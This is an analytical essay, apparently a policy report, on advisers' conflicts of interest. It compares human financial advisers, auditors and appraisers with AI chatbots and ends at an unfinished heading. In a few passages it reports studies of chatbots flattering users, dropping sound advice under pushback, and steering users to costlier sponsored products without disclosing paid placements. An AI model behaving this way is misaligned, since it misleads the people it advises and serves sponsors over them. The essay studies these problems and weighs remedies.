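People who say they would use a chatbot again may not come back. The ratings in OpenAI's A/B test came from people using the product for their own purposes, but a thumbs-up records how someone felt about one reply, and users may return for many reasons. A developer could learn more by giving randomly chosen users a more candid version for several months and counting how many still used it at the end.

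Public discussion gives some idea of how users react. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a large Reddit forum on ChatGPT, written between July and December 2025. Many users found the praise irritating and wanted the chatbot to get to the point. Some tested whether it would flatter them. One, who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up, deliberately gave it weak business ideas and reported that it endorsed them all. Others compared its replies with those of rival chatbots.

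But people who were isolated or coping with trauma or mental illness often sought out the affirmation and said it helped them. Anderson and colleagues note a similar split in the response to OpenAI's changes, with users complaining when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when it became cold. People who post on a forum about ChatGPT are not typical users, and their posts don't show who stopped using it. But the posts suggest that an average preference for or against sycophancy may hide two groups who want opposite things. A developer who looks only at the average could easily miss the people most at risk, since they may also be the most loyal users.

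The measurements of models are also becoming outdated. Cheng and colleagues tested models between March and August 2025, and developers have since replaced most of them. Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison is more recent, but it covers economic decisions and counts arguments, so it can't show whether newer models are more likely to tell someone that he owes an apology.

### What differs from a human adviser

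A human flatterer usually wants something. Du, Lyu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* that he also adapts to the person he is flattering, often in front of others who may see through it. A chatbot's agreeableness comes instead from training, appears across all kinds of subjects and users, and mostly operates in private conversations where no bystander can object. Du and colleagues also cite evidence that models often abandon a position when the user pushes back, even without a better argument. A chatbot that starts with sound advice may therefore drop it within a few replies.

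The scale of AI advice matters more, because one model advises millions of people and exposes them all to the same faults. A client with a bad human adviser can hope that the next one will be different, but a second opinion from the same model is worth little. One from a competitor's model may not be worth much more if both companies trained on similar ratings.

The same centralisation makes faults easier to correct. Retraining thousands of financial advisers takes years, while OpenAI replaced the faulty GPT-4o for every user within days. It had also introduced the fault for every user just as fast, with an update that had passed the company's tests.

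AI advisers are also much easier to test. The undercover visits in Boston all differed slightly, but anyone can put the same question to a model a thousand times and change only the sentence that reveals what the user hopes to hear. If the advice changes and nothing else in the question justifies it, the model is tailoring its advice to please the user, and testers can show this without knowing the cause. Replies vary by chance, so one trial is not enough, and a result may no longer hold after the company updates the model. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may also treat a long-standing user differently from a tester with a new account.

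Conflicted loyalty is almost as hard to isolate as it was in Boston, because outsiders still can't vary what the company earns, for instance from advertising in the assistant.

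## Changing who pays the adviser, and disclosing it

If a lender pays a company to have its chatbot recommend the lender's loans, a government could ban the payment or require the company to disclose it. Where an expert certifies something, as a garage does when it passes a car, the government could also stop whoever needs the certificate from choosing the inspector. Disclosure is by far the most common choice. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes it, and that some require nothing else.

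### Guessing the coins in a jar

In principle, a client who learns that his adviser earns a commission can discount the advice. For this to work, the client has to guess how much the commission has biased the advice, and the adviser has to give the same advice as he did before disclosing it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether people meet these conditions in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Cain describes the experiment more fully in his dissertation, which has the same title.

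The participants were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University, who played either clients or advisers. Clients estimated the value of the coins in six jars after seeing each for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and sent a client a written suggestion. A client earned $5 for an estimate within 50 cents of the true value, and less for a worse one.

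Some advisers also earned more when the client was accurate. The others earned more, up to $5.50, the further the client's estimate rose above the true value. Some of these advisers' clients saw a note in bold type under the suggestion explaining how the adviser earned money, while the rest were told nothing about it. All the advisers privately wrote down their own best estimate, for a small bonus if it was accurate, which showed how much they exaggerated.

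| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from a high estimate, client not told | Adviser gains from a high estimate, client told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Client's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of client's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Client's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
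| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosing the conflict raised advisers' average suggestion by $4. Clients who knew about the conflict departed from the advice by only about $2.50 more than those who didn't, so they made larger errors and earned less, while their advisers earned more.

The jars held $18.16 on average and most people guessed too low, so the inflated advice brought the warned clients' average estimate almost exactly to the true value. These clients still did worse because they guessed too high on some occasions and too low on others. The increases in exaggeration and in clients' errors were statistically significant, but the differences in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold (P = 0.052 for clients and 0.07 for advisers).

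The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people, using the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which participants could judge better. Each client kept the same adviser throughout, and the advisers copied out the disclosure by hand. Loewenstein and colleagues report that clients again earned less when they knew about the conflict.

### Why a warning can backfire

Advisers may exaggerate more after a disclosure because they expect the client to discount their advice. They may also feel that fairly warned clients must look after themselves, an explanation known as moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested the two explanations separately. As Loewenstein and colleagues summarise the results, many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down for fear that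 clients would dismiss it. The evidence for moral licensing was stronger. People judged it less unethical to mislead a client who had received a disclosure.

A disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In an experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, participants chose between two rolls of a die for prizes. One roll was worth more than twice as much as the other, but some advisers gained only if the participant chose the worse one. Among participants whose advisers recommended the worse roll, 52% took it when they didn't know about the conflict and 81% when they did. Those who knew trusted the advice less, but turning it down would have implied that the adviser was corrupt, and they felt pressure to help him once they knew he would gain from it. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports this pattern of distrust and compliance across six experiments.

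The pressure eased when participants could choose in private, when they had time to think, or when someone other than the adviser secretly told them about the conflict. These changes cost little. For instance, a clinic could send patients a list of the payments its doctors receive before the visit and let them decide at home whether to join a drug trial.

Disclosing a conflict can also hurt honest advisers. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, Sah and Feiler (2020) studied advisers who gave good advice but had to disclose a conflict. They called the resulting damage to the relationship a "disclosure penalty".

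### When the adviser can turn the money down

Unlike the advisers with the coin jars, many real advisers can avoid the conflict. A doctor, for example, can decline to meet a drug company's representatives. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) asked whether disclosure would lead advisers to refuse the money.

The clients had to estimate how many dots in a large grid were filled in, but could see only a small corner of it. The advisers knew the answer. In the first experiment, every adviser earned more if the client guessed too high, and disclosing this again made the advice worse. The average suggestion was 29 dots too high without disclosure and 92 too high with it.

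In the second experiment, advisers could choose between the conflicted pay, which offered up to $10, and $5 if the client was accurate. Without disclosure, 63% chose the conflicted pay. When they had to disclose their choice, 33% did, and the share of clients who got within ten dots of the right answer rose from 14% to 35%. Most of the advisers who turned down the conflicted pay gave ethical reasons, and they earned less on average than those who accepted it. In a third experiment, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict without disclosure, and 16% did when they had to disclose. When they could decide whether to disclose, but the client would learn if they had declined, 23% accepted it.

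Disclosure seems to work mainly by changing what advisers accept, and much less by helping clients interpret advice. Evidence from American medicine only partly fits this. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2021) cites research on laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public. In states with such laws, payments fell among doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose among those who had accepted more. After the federal law of 2012, average payments barely changed, but companies paid more money to fewer doctors. Publicity may have deterred doctors who had little to lose by refusing, while the heavily paid ones kept accepting. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions for antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, but both branded and generic prescriptions fell, so it's unclear whether patients got better treatment or just less treatment.

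*Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure can reduce bias where advisers think the norm is to put clients first, and increase it where they think the norm is self-interest. Disclosure would then work better in a good hospital than on a sales floor, where clients need it more. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) adds that experiments favouring disclosure often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Deck and Tracy used coin jars to study advisers with reputations to protect, and concluded that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. That depends on clients finding out which advisers misled them, which they seldom can when the advice is about a pension rather than a jar of coins.

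None of this touches client-pleasing. An adviser could disclose that he hopes the client will come back, but the client knows that already.

### Banning commission

A ban on commission doesn't depend on how clients respond to a warning. From 31 December 2012, the UK financial regulator's Retail Distribution Review rules stopped investment companies from paying advisers commission on new recommendations to ordinary savers. Advisers had to agree a charge with the client instead.

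Two years later the consultancy Europe Economics reviewed the results for the regulator. Advisers had moved from products that used to pay high commission to ones that had paid little or none, such as index funds. Product charges had fallen by at least the amount of the old commission, though some clients were paying more for advice. The rules also required advisers to hold a higher qualification, so the ban may not have caused all of these changes. That training might have helped the Canadian advisers who bought expensive funds for themselves more than a ban would have.

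The new arrangement suits wealthy clients better than small savers. If five hours of advice cost £750, the fee is less than 0.4% of a £200,000 portfolio but 7.5% of a £10,000 one, and few people will pay an adviser that much of their savings directly. In 2016 the Financial Advice Market Review, which the Treasury and the regulator ran together, concluded that advice was affordable mainly for the better off. Several large banks had stopped advising small savers around the time of the ban, though fines for bad advice had also made that business less attractive. Losing access to advice doesn't always harm savers, since one who keeps his index funds because he can't afford an adviser is better off than one whom a commission-paid adviser talks out of them.

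Australia introduced a similar ban in July 2013, but exempted much of life insurance and let many existing commissions continue until 2021. The number of advisers there fell by more than a third between 2018 and 2023. Stricter education requirements and a public inquiry into misconduct probably contributed, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of the ban.

A commission ban removes an adviser's conflicted loyalty but not his wish to keep clients, and could even strengthen that wish. An adviser who used to earn most of his income from fund companies now earns all of it from clients, so he has more to lose by upsetting them.

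Fees can also create new conflicts. An adviser who charges 0.75% a year of the money he manages would lose £750 a year if a client withdrew £100,000 to pay off a mortgage. The adviser may therefore tell the client to stay invested, even though nobody is paying him a commission.

### Auditors by lottery in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence for changing who pays comes from factory audits, which produce certificates rather than advice. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. The factory chose and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution in its air and waste water. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. An honest audit at a typical textile plant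 would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking the measurements.

For two years, 2009 and 2010, the researchers and the state's pollution regulator changed the system for about half of 473 factories, which they chose at random:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor by lottery.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned without warning to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
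4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to some factories still under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. The table shows how many particulate readings (soot and dust from factory boilers) fell just below the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

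| Particulate readings just below the limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 73% | 39% |
| According to the engineers | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, the auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the particulate limit, while the engineers' figure was 59%. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80%, though the cluster just below the limit shows that some remained.

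Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied. The increase therefore came from changing who could hire the auditors and who would check their work, not from more honest firms joining the new scheme.

Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives this as a fall of 28%. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The reduction came from water pollution and from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator saves its harshest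 penalties for factories far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had the water or electricity cut off at least once at about a tenth of the factories. Honest audits would probably have changed much less if nobody had acted on them.

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they can't tell which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests the bonus helped. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Checks alone would do little if a lenient auditor could still win more business, as would a lottery alone if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

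According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checking in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015. J-PAL reports that software now assigns auditors across the state and that factories pay a fixed amount. The source of the auditor's pay apparently matters less than whether the factory can withhold it.

Assigning experts to clients by lottery removes the rewards for both pleasing and disloyalty, because an expert can't keep a client by being lenient. Lotteries suit certificates better than advice, because a patient who couldn't choose his doctor also couldn't leave a careless one.

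### Who picks the appraiser

The United States tried a weaker version for house appraisals. From May 2009, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy many American mortgages, accepted only loans that followed a new code. The code barred mortgage brokers and loan officers, who often earn money when a loan goes through, from choosing the appraiser. The lender could still choose one through other staff or an outside management company.

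Ding and Nakamura studied the code for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and found that it made inflated valuations less likely, as intended. It also made low valuations considerably more common and mortgages harder to get after the financial crisis. A reform that makes judgments stricter doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. A low appraisal can be wrong too, and the code's designers, unlike the regulator in Gujarat, did not send a second expert to measure the same thing.

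### Paid recommendations in AI assistants

Companies now have several ways to earn money from what their AI assistants recommend. OpenAI introduced shopping inside ChatGPT in September 2025 and said that merchants would pay a fee on completed purchases. In January 2026 it announced a test of labelled advertisements for users of its free and cheapest plans. It promised that neither the fees nor the advertisements would influence ChatGPT's answers. In May 2026 Google announced Universal Cart, a shopping hub that uses AI agents. Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers*, written after a workshop with Stanford researchers on loyal agents, warned that such products could become "sophisticated sales funnels".

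A payment that changes an AI adviser's answer differs from an advertisement shown beside the answer. Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, describe a study of such payments by researchers at the University of Washington and Princeton. With company incentives in place, most models steered users towards more expensive sponsored products, even when these cost twice as much as an identical alternative. They also failed to disclose paid placements and recommended sponsored payday loans.

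Owens and Law work for an advocacy group, the Groundwork Collaborative, and cite the study to support new legal duties for AI agents. But comparing identical products is a good test. No user would rather pay double for the same thing, so the models can't be recommending the more expensive one to please the user. The study shows that models will serve a sponsor, but not how often companies have them do so.

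Owens and Law also report that Walmart's chief executive told investors in April 2026 that shoppers who used Sparky, the company's AI assistant, spent about 35% more than those who didn't. This is weaker evidence, because people with a long shopping list may be more likely to ask for help.

### Labels, bans and subscriptions

A user who sees that an answer is sponsored still has to guess how much to correct for the bias, as the client had to guess how much to subtract from the adviser's estimate of the coin jar. Other findings about human advisers may not apply to AI. People may feel less embarrassed to refuse a chatbot than a doctor, and they usually consult it in private. Privacy reduced the pressure to follow advice in the die experiment. Researchers can easily test whether a model exaggerates more after disclosing a payment by running the same request with and without the disclosure.

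Disclosure could also discourage developers from taking the money, as it did for the advisers in the dots experiment. But those advisers gave up only a few dollars, mostly for reasons of conscience, and a company that answers to investors would be giving up far more. Disclosure also helps users only if they read it before the purchase, and when an agent buys something on its own, they may not see it until the money is spent.

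A ban on paid recommendations would avoid these difficulties, but it would have to cover more than commissions. A shop's own assistant can favour the shop's most profitable goods without any outside payment, just as a bank's adviser can favour the bank's own funds.

Some companies have voluntarily kept advertising out of some or all of their plans. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its assistant, Claude, would remain free of it, and OpenAI exempted its more expensive plans. The company then has no advertiser to please when a subscriber asks for advice, but it still earns more if he keeps subscribing. Suppose that a subscription costs $20 a month, that the typical user would otherwise stay for another year, and that telling him his business plan is poor makes him two percentage points more likely to cancel at once. Being candid then costs the company $4.80 in expected revenue (2% of $240),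 which could easily exceed what an advertiser would pay to appear in the same conversation.

Subscriptions end the advertiser's influence and also give the company less reason to keep a user talking, as long as he renews. Advertising income grows with every extra conversation, but a subscriber on a flat fee pays the same however little he uses the product, and each answer costs the company money to produce. Users who can't afford the subscription would be left with the advertisements, much as small savers in Britain were left without an adviser.

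### Who chooses the evaluator

AI developers often hire outside organisations to test their models. If the developer chooses the evaluator, pays it and decides whether to invite it back, the evaluator is in much the same position as an auditor under Gujarat's old system. The evaluator may still do honest work, but readers of its report cannot tell whether it has.

An alternative based on the Gujarat reforms would have developers pay a fixed levy into a pool, a regulator assign evaluators by lottery from an approved list, and a second team repeat a sample of the tests. Repeating a test is easier with an AI model than with a factory chimney, provided the developer keeps the tested version available and both teams run each question often enough to average out random variation.

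Other conditions would be harder to meet. Gujarat had 34 to 42 audit firms to draw from in each year of the experiment, but a lottery among three or four evaluators would repeatedly assign each one to the same developers. An evaluator that also hoped to sell a developer other services would still have a reason to be lenient. The factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run cleaner that day, and a developer that knows the test questions can likewise train its model to answer them well. The auditors also measured pollution against a legal limit, such as 150 milligrams of particulates per cubic metre, but no law limits how often an assistant may side with a user who is wrong.

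## Imposing a duty of loyalty on financial advisers

Banning commissions removes one reason for bad advice. A fiduciary duty may leave the adviser's pay unchanged, but it makes the adviser answerable to the client for putting it ahead of the client's interests.

### One client, two funds

Suppose a client has $50,000 to invest for 20 years and can choose between two funds that hold the same shares. One charges 0.1% a year. The other charges 1.1% and pays part of that to the adviser who sells it. If the shares return 6% a year before charges, the cheaper fund will grow to about $157,400 and the other to about $130,200. The higher fee costs the client about $27,000, or 17% of what the cheaper fund would have given him.

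Until 2020, American brokers worked under a suitability rule, which required them to have reasonable grounds for thinking that an investment fitted the client's age, finances and goals. If two similar share funds both suited a client, the broker could recommend the more expensive one and keep the commission.

A fiduciary must also look into the alternatives under his duty of care, and he would find that the costly fund offers nothing in return for its fee. His duty of loyalty forbids him to recommend the fund for the sake of the commission. He can still recommend an expensive product if it meets a need of the client's that a cheaper one does not.

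American law has several standards between selling and full fiduciary duty, and they differ mainly in how they treat the commission.

| Standard | Whom it covers | What it requires of the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability | Brokers, until 2020 | The product must fit the client; commission allowed |
| Regulation Best Interest | Brokers, since 2020 | Must weigh costs and alternatives and not put his own interest first; commission allowed |
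| Investment Advisers Act | Registered investment advisers | Must serve the client's best interest; may keep a conflict if he discloses it fully and the client consents |
| Federal retirement law | Anyone who meets the five-part test below | May not take commission on his own advice unless an exemption applies |

The third standard relies on the client's informed consent, so it has the weaknesses of disclosure.

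### The five-part test and attempts to replace it

The US Labor Department enforces the federal law on retirement plans, which Congress passed in 1974. Under a regulation from the following year, a person paid for investment advice is a fiduciary only if all five of these conditions hold:

1. He advises on the value of investments or on whether to buy or sell them.
2. He does so regularly.
3. He and the saver have an agreement or understanding to that effect.
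4. They both understand that the advice will be a primary basis for the saver's decisions.
5. He tailors the advice to the saver's needs.

The second condition excludes some of the most important advice people get. Someone who retires with $300,000 in an employer's plan may meet an adviser once and, on the adviser's recommendation, move all of it into an individual retirement account, a transfer known as a rollover. That could be the largest financial decision of the saver's life, but because the adviser gave advice only once, he can argue that he is not a fiduciary.

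The Labor Department has tried three times since 2010 to widen the definition. Its second attempt got furthest. InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities* dates the proposal to April 2015 and the final rule to April 2016. The rule covered one-off recommendations and let firms keep taking commissions if they met certain conditions, including promising in an enforceable contract to act in the client's best interest. Part of the rule took effect in 2017, but a federal appeals court struck down the rule in 2018. The court held that a fiduciary relationship requires special trust and confidence, and that these are ordinarily absent between a salesperson and a customer.

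The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers, then replaced suitability with Regulation Best Interest. A broker following it should not recommend the more expensive fund in the example, because he has to consider cost and the two funds are otherwise the same. But he usually has no duty to monitor the investment afterwards. The regulation also does not cover annuities that are purely insurance products, which fall under state insurance rules.

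The Labor Department's third attempt, in 2024, would again have covered one-off advice on rollovers, but it never took effect. According to Mondaq's *DOL Rolls Back 2024 Fiduciary Rule And 2020 Interpretation Of Five-Part Test* (2026), two federal courts in Texas suspended the rule in July 2024 after industry groups sued. *DOL Rollover Requirements Under PTE 2020-02 Remain in Effect After Federal Courts* (Antonakakis, 2026) reports that the department stopped defending it in November 2025. The courts annulled the rule on 12 and 17 March 2026. A day after the second ruling, the department reinstated the 1975 test and said it had "no current plans" to write another rule.

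Some duties on rollovers still apply. An exemption from 2020 lets a fiduciary take commission on retirement advice if he first analyses whether the rollover is in the client's best interest. He must also give his reasons in writing, describe his fees and conflicts, and acknowledge that he is a fiduciary. His firm must review its compliance every year, and a senior executive must certify the result. When the department issued the exemption, it said a first recommendation could count as "regular" advice if the adviser expected to give more. Two courts rejected that interpretation, and the department withdrew it in March 2026. An adviser who meets the saver only once can therefore often avoid these conditions.

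Opinions differ on how much the defeat matters. Daniel Aronowitz, the Labor Department official in charge, said the 2024 rule had wrongly treated brokers and insurance agents as fiduciaries where no relationship of trust existed. That describes the law better than it describes the client's view, since a saver who asks a "financial adviser" where to put a pension probably does trust the adviser. Knut Rostad, who runs a non-profit institute that campaigns for fiduciary standards, told The Daily Upside, in *Bye-Bye, Biden-Era Fiduciary Rule. Here's What Comes Next*, that the ruling would change nothing for the vast majority of advisers and brokers, who would go on as before without worrying about liability.

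### What happened to annuity buyers

Studies of the duty's effects have focused on annuities, contracts in which an insurer takes a saver's money and can later pay it back as income. Annuities are complicated and their commissions vary widely, so they are a good test of whether a duty of loyalty changes what advisers sell.

Courts in some states, but not others, hold brokers to a fiduciary duty under common law, the law that judges make through their decisions. In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025) used this difference to study sales of deferred annuities, which start paying out some years after purchase. They compared records of individual sales in counties on either side of state borders, where customers should be fairly similar. They also checked sales by registered investment advisers, who owe a fiduciary duty in every state. If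 brokers' sales differ across a border but investment advisers' sales do not, the duty is a more likely cause than differences between customers.

The duty raised buyers' risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points a year. On $50,000 invested for 20 years, an increase in the annual return from 5% to 5.25% would add about $6,500, or about a quarter of the loss in the two-fund example. The duty also reduced the number of affected firms entering the market by 16%.

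Those two results could have the same cause. Suppose the duty costs every firm an extra $20,000 a year in lawyers and paperwork, whatever it sells. The least profitable firms will leave the market. If those firms gave the worst advice, the average quality of advice will improve even though no remaining firm has changed what it recommends. In that case, a government could get the same improvement by charging $20,000 a year for a licence.

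The duty may instead make bad advice more expensive to give. Suppose a poor annuity pays the firm $1,000 more than a good one. If selling it adds $600 in expected legal costs, the firm still earns $400 more by selling the poor one. If it adds $1,200, the firm earns $200 less. Firms then have a reason to change their recommendations, and those that relied on poor annuities have a reason to leave the market.

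Bhattacharya and colleagues built a model of the market to separate the two explanations and found that both contributed. In their simulations, advice kept improving as the duty got stricter. This result depends on the model, and a real duty much stricter than any American state has tried could have effects that cannot be predicted from the data.

### Sales before the 2016 rule

In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, Egan, Ge and Tang (2022) studied the Labor Department's second attempt by examining variable annuities, whose value rises and falls with the funds they invest in. They explain that insurers typically pay brokers more for selling more expensive annuities, and estimate that sales responded four times as strongly to brokers' interests as to investors'.

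After the department proposed its rule, sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52%. Sales also became more sensitive to what the products cost investors, and insurers made cheaper ones relatively more available. Over the same period, according to InvestmentNews, sales of all variable annuities fell by 19%, from $32 billion in the first quarter of 2015 to $26 billion a year later.

Both quarters came before the final rule, so no broker yet owed the new duty. Sales may have fallen because firms were preparing for it, or for other reasons, such as the drop in share prices at the start of 2016. The shift away from expensive products is better evidence of the rule's effect than the fall in total sales, because a general decline would not easily explain why sales of expensive products fell so much more than the rest.

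The split between buyers who switched to a cheaper annuity and those who bought none depends on how large the expensive group was. If expensive annuities made up half of sales at the start, their sales fell by about $8.3 billion a quarter while total sales fell by $6 billion, so sales of other annuities must have risen by about $2.3 billion. If they made up only a third, sales of the others fell slightly. Either way, some of the people who bought no annuity may have put their money into an ordinary fund, which could have suited them better.

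Both studies compared the duty with the old suitability rule. Brokers now have to follow Regulation Best Interest, so a fiduciary duty would probably add less today for the products that regulation covers. The gain could still be close to the original estimate for insurance products that it doesn't cover.

### Do small savers lose their advisers?

Industry groups argue that a fiduciary duty leaves people of modest means with no advice. Finseca (2026), a trade association for financial professionals, welcomed the end of the 2024 rule on these grounds. It cited a study by the consultancy Deloitte in which more than 10 million accounts, holding about $900 billion, lost access to professional guidance because of the 2016 rule.

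The study is weaker evidence than it sounds. The brokers' trade association commissioned it, and it drew on 21 of the association's member firms. It counted accounts whose owners could no longer get advice from a broker paid by commission, but some of those owners could pay a fee for advice instead. The average account held about $90,000, but we can't tell from that average how many accounts were small. Finseca also said the 2024 rule had put up barriers for savers, although the courts had suspended the rule before it took effect.

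The objection is still partly right, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small account, as it did under the British ban on commission. If an adviser spends three hours documenting a recommendation at $100 an hour, the $300 cost is 3% of a $10,000 account. A gain of 0.25 percentage points is worth only $25 to that client in the first year, so if the adviser passes on the full cost, the client will need years to recover it.

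The state comparisons are the best evidence available on whether this drives savers out. In another version of the paper, Bhattacharya and colleagues reported that returns rose "without decreasing transacted volume", which suggests that customers of the missing firms mostly bought from someone else. The published version's abstract includes the gain in returns but not the finding about volume. Volume could also hold steady even if advisers lost small clients, because one new client with $100,000 makes up for ten with $10,000 each.

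In 2012, Finke and Langdon studied small clients more directly by surveying about 200 brokers in states with and without a strict fiduciary duty. Brokers in both groups of states reported similar shares of lower-income clients, and the number of brokers per household was about the same in each group. A survey of that size could miss a moderate difference, but it should have detected an exodus on the scale the industry predicts.

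Some firms do stay away from states with a fiduciary duty, but nobody has shown that small savers there go without advice. The evidence therefore does not support the strong form of the objection.

### Loyal to a client who is wrong

All of this evidence concerns products that pay the adviser more. We can learn little from it about how advisers treat clients who have bad ideas of their own. Suppose a woman has $500,000, 60% of it in her employer's shares. She is proud of the company and doesn't want to sell. Her adviser is a fiduciary who takes no commission and charges her 1% a year.

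One argument is that the duty of loyalty won't help a client who holds undiversified shares. Her adviser earns no more if she keeps the shares than if she swaps them for a fund, so he isn't self-dealing. The duty of care requires him to be competent, but he can meet it with a sentence about diversification on page nine of an annual letter. Neither duty gives him a financial reason to press her to diversify.

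The first step of that argument can be challenged. The adviser earns $5,000 a year for as long as the client stays, and if he keeps quiet to protect that fee, he is serving himself at her expense. In a 1963 decision on investment advisers, the Supreme Court was concerned with any interest that might lead an adviser, even unconsciously, to give advice that was not disinterested. Wanting to keep a client is such an interest. But every adviser who charges a fee has it, and the law can hardly treat ordinary pay as a breach. To win on this ground, a client would have to prove why her adviser stayed silent.

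The duty of care is more promising because the client only has to show that a competent adviser would have spoken up, without proving a motive. Schoar reports that fiduciaries reinforced clients' mistakes less often than brokers did, which is consistent with this but cannot show that the duty caused the difference.

The more likely a claim is, the more the threat of it changes the adviser's incentives. Suppose a client would otherwise stay for ten years, and arguing with her makes her ten percentage points more likely to leave at once. Arguing then costs the adviser about $5,000 in expected fees. If keeping quiet carries a 2% risk of a successful claim for $50,000, its expected cost is $1,000, so he is still better off keeping quiet. The risk would have to exceed 10% for him to be better off arguing.

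In practice, an adviser who goes along with a client's wish to keep her shares probably runs little legal risk. If the shares rise, she has no loss to claim for. If they fall, she may blame the company, or remember that she was the one who wanted to keep them. Advisers also judge a client's best interest partly by her stated aims and tolerance for risk. An adviser who wants to avoid an argument can record that she is comfortable with risk, which makes her portfolio look like a reasonable match.

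### Who made the decision

Courts have held fiduciaries liable for unwise investments that involved no self-dealing, but mainly where the fiduciary controlled the money. A New York bank was executor of an estate with 71% of its value in Kodak shares, and kept most of them for years while the price collapsed. In 1997, in *Matter of Janes*, the state's highest court upheld an award of about $4 million against the bank. As executor, the bank could sell the shares itself, which an adviser cannot do when the client makes the decisions.

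American courts have been much less willing to make someone else pay for losses when the client makes the decisions. Henryk de Kwiatkowski, a racehorse breeder, placed huge bets on the dollar through the investment bank Bear Stearns and lost about $215 million in the mid-1990s. A jury found the bank negligent and awarded him $111.5 million. A federal appeals court threw out the award in 2002, holding that a broker normally has no continuing duty to advise a client who makes his own decisions or warn him about risk. A novice with a fiduciary adviser would have a better case than de Kwiatkowski, an experienced speculator using a broker, but the ruling shows how much weight a court can give to the client's own choice.

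That choice is not always a defence. In *Hughes v. Northwestern University* (2022), employees complained that their retirement plan included overpriced funds. A lower court had dismissed the case partly because the plan also offered the cheap funds they wanted. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the people running the plan had their own duty to remove imprudent funds, whatever else employees could have picked. The ruling let the claim go forward but did not decide whether the university was at fault. It also concerned which funds the plan offered, so it would not oblige anyone to talk an employee out of choosing a bad fund.

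British regulators use the term "insistent client" for someone who wants to act against an adviser's recommendation. The adviser may carry out the client's wishes, but must first make clear that he advises against them, explain the risks and keep a record, if possible in the client's own words. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and firms, has upheld complaints from people who gave up secure pensions after being labelled insistent. In some of these cases it concluded that the adviser had not warned them properly, or that they would have followed clear advice to stay. These decisions come close to holding advisers liable for giving clients what they wanted, but they rest on detailed conduct rules, not a general duty of loyalty.

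A rule of this kind gives the adviser a reason to state unwelcome advice at least once, but also a reason to treat the warning as a formality. He could read out the risks, remark that plenty of his clients do the same thing, and ask the client to sign. A regulator that checked only his files would find that he had given every warning, but might not find out that he had played them down.

A regulator could learn more by sending undercover clients to both fiduciaries and brokers. Each client would have most of their savings in one company's shares. Half would say they love the company, and half would say they have no view of it. If fiduciaries recommended selling equally often to both groups, and brokers did not, the duty of loyalty would be a plausible cause, though the regulator would still have to rule out differences between the people who become fiduciaries and those who become brokers.

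## Imposing a duty of loyalty on the makers of AI advisers

A client can sue a human adviser who betrays her, but she would gain nothing by suing a chatbot, which has no money and is not a legal person. Anyone who wants to impose a duty of loyalty on AI advice therefore has to decide which company owes the duty, to whom, from what moment, what it forbids and who enforces it. Lawyers were already debating these questions about search engines and social networks.

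### Information fiduciaries

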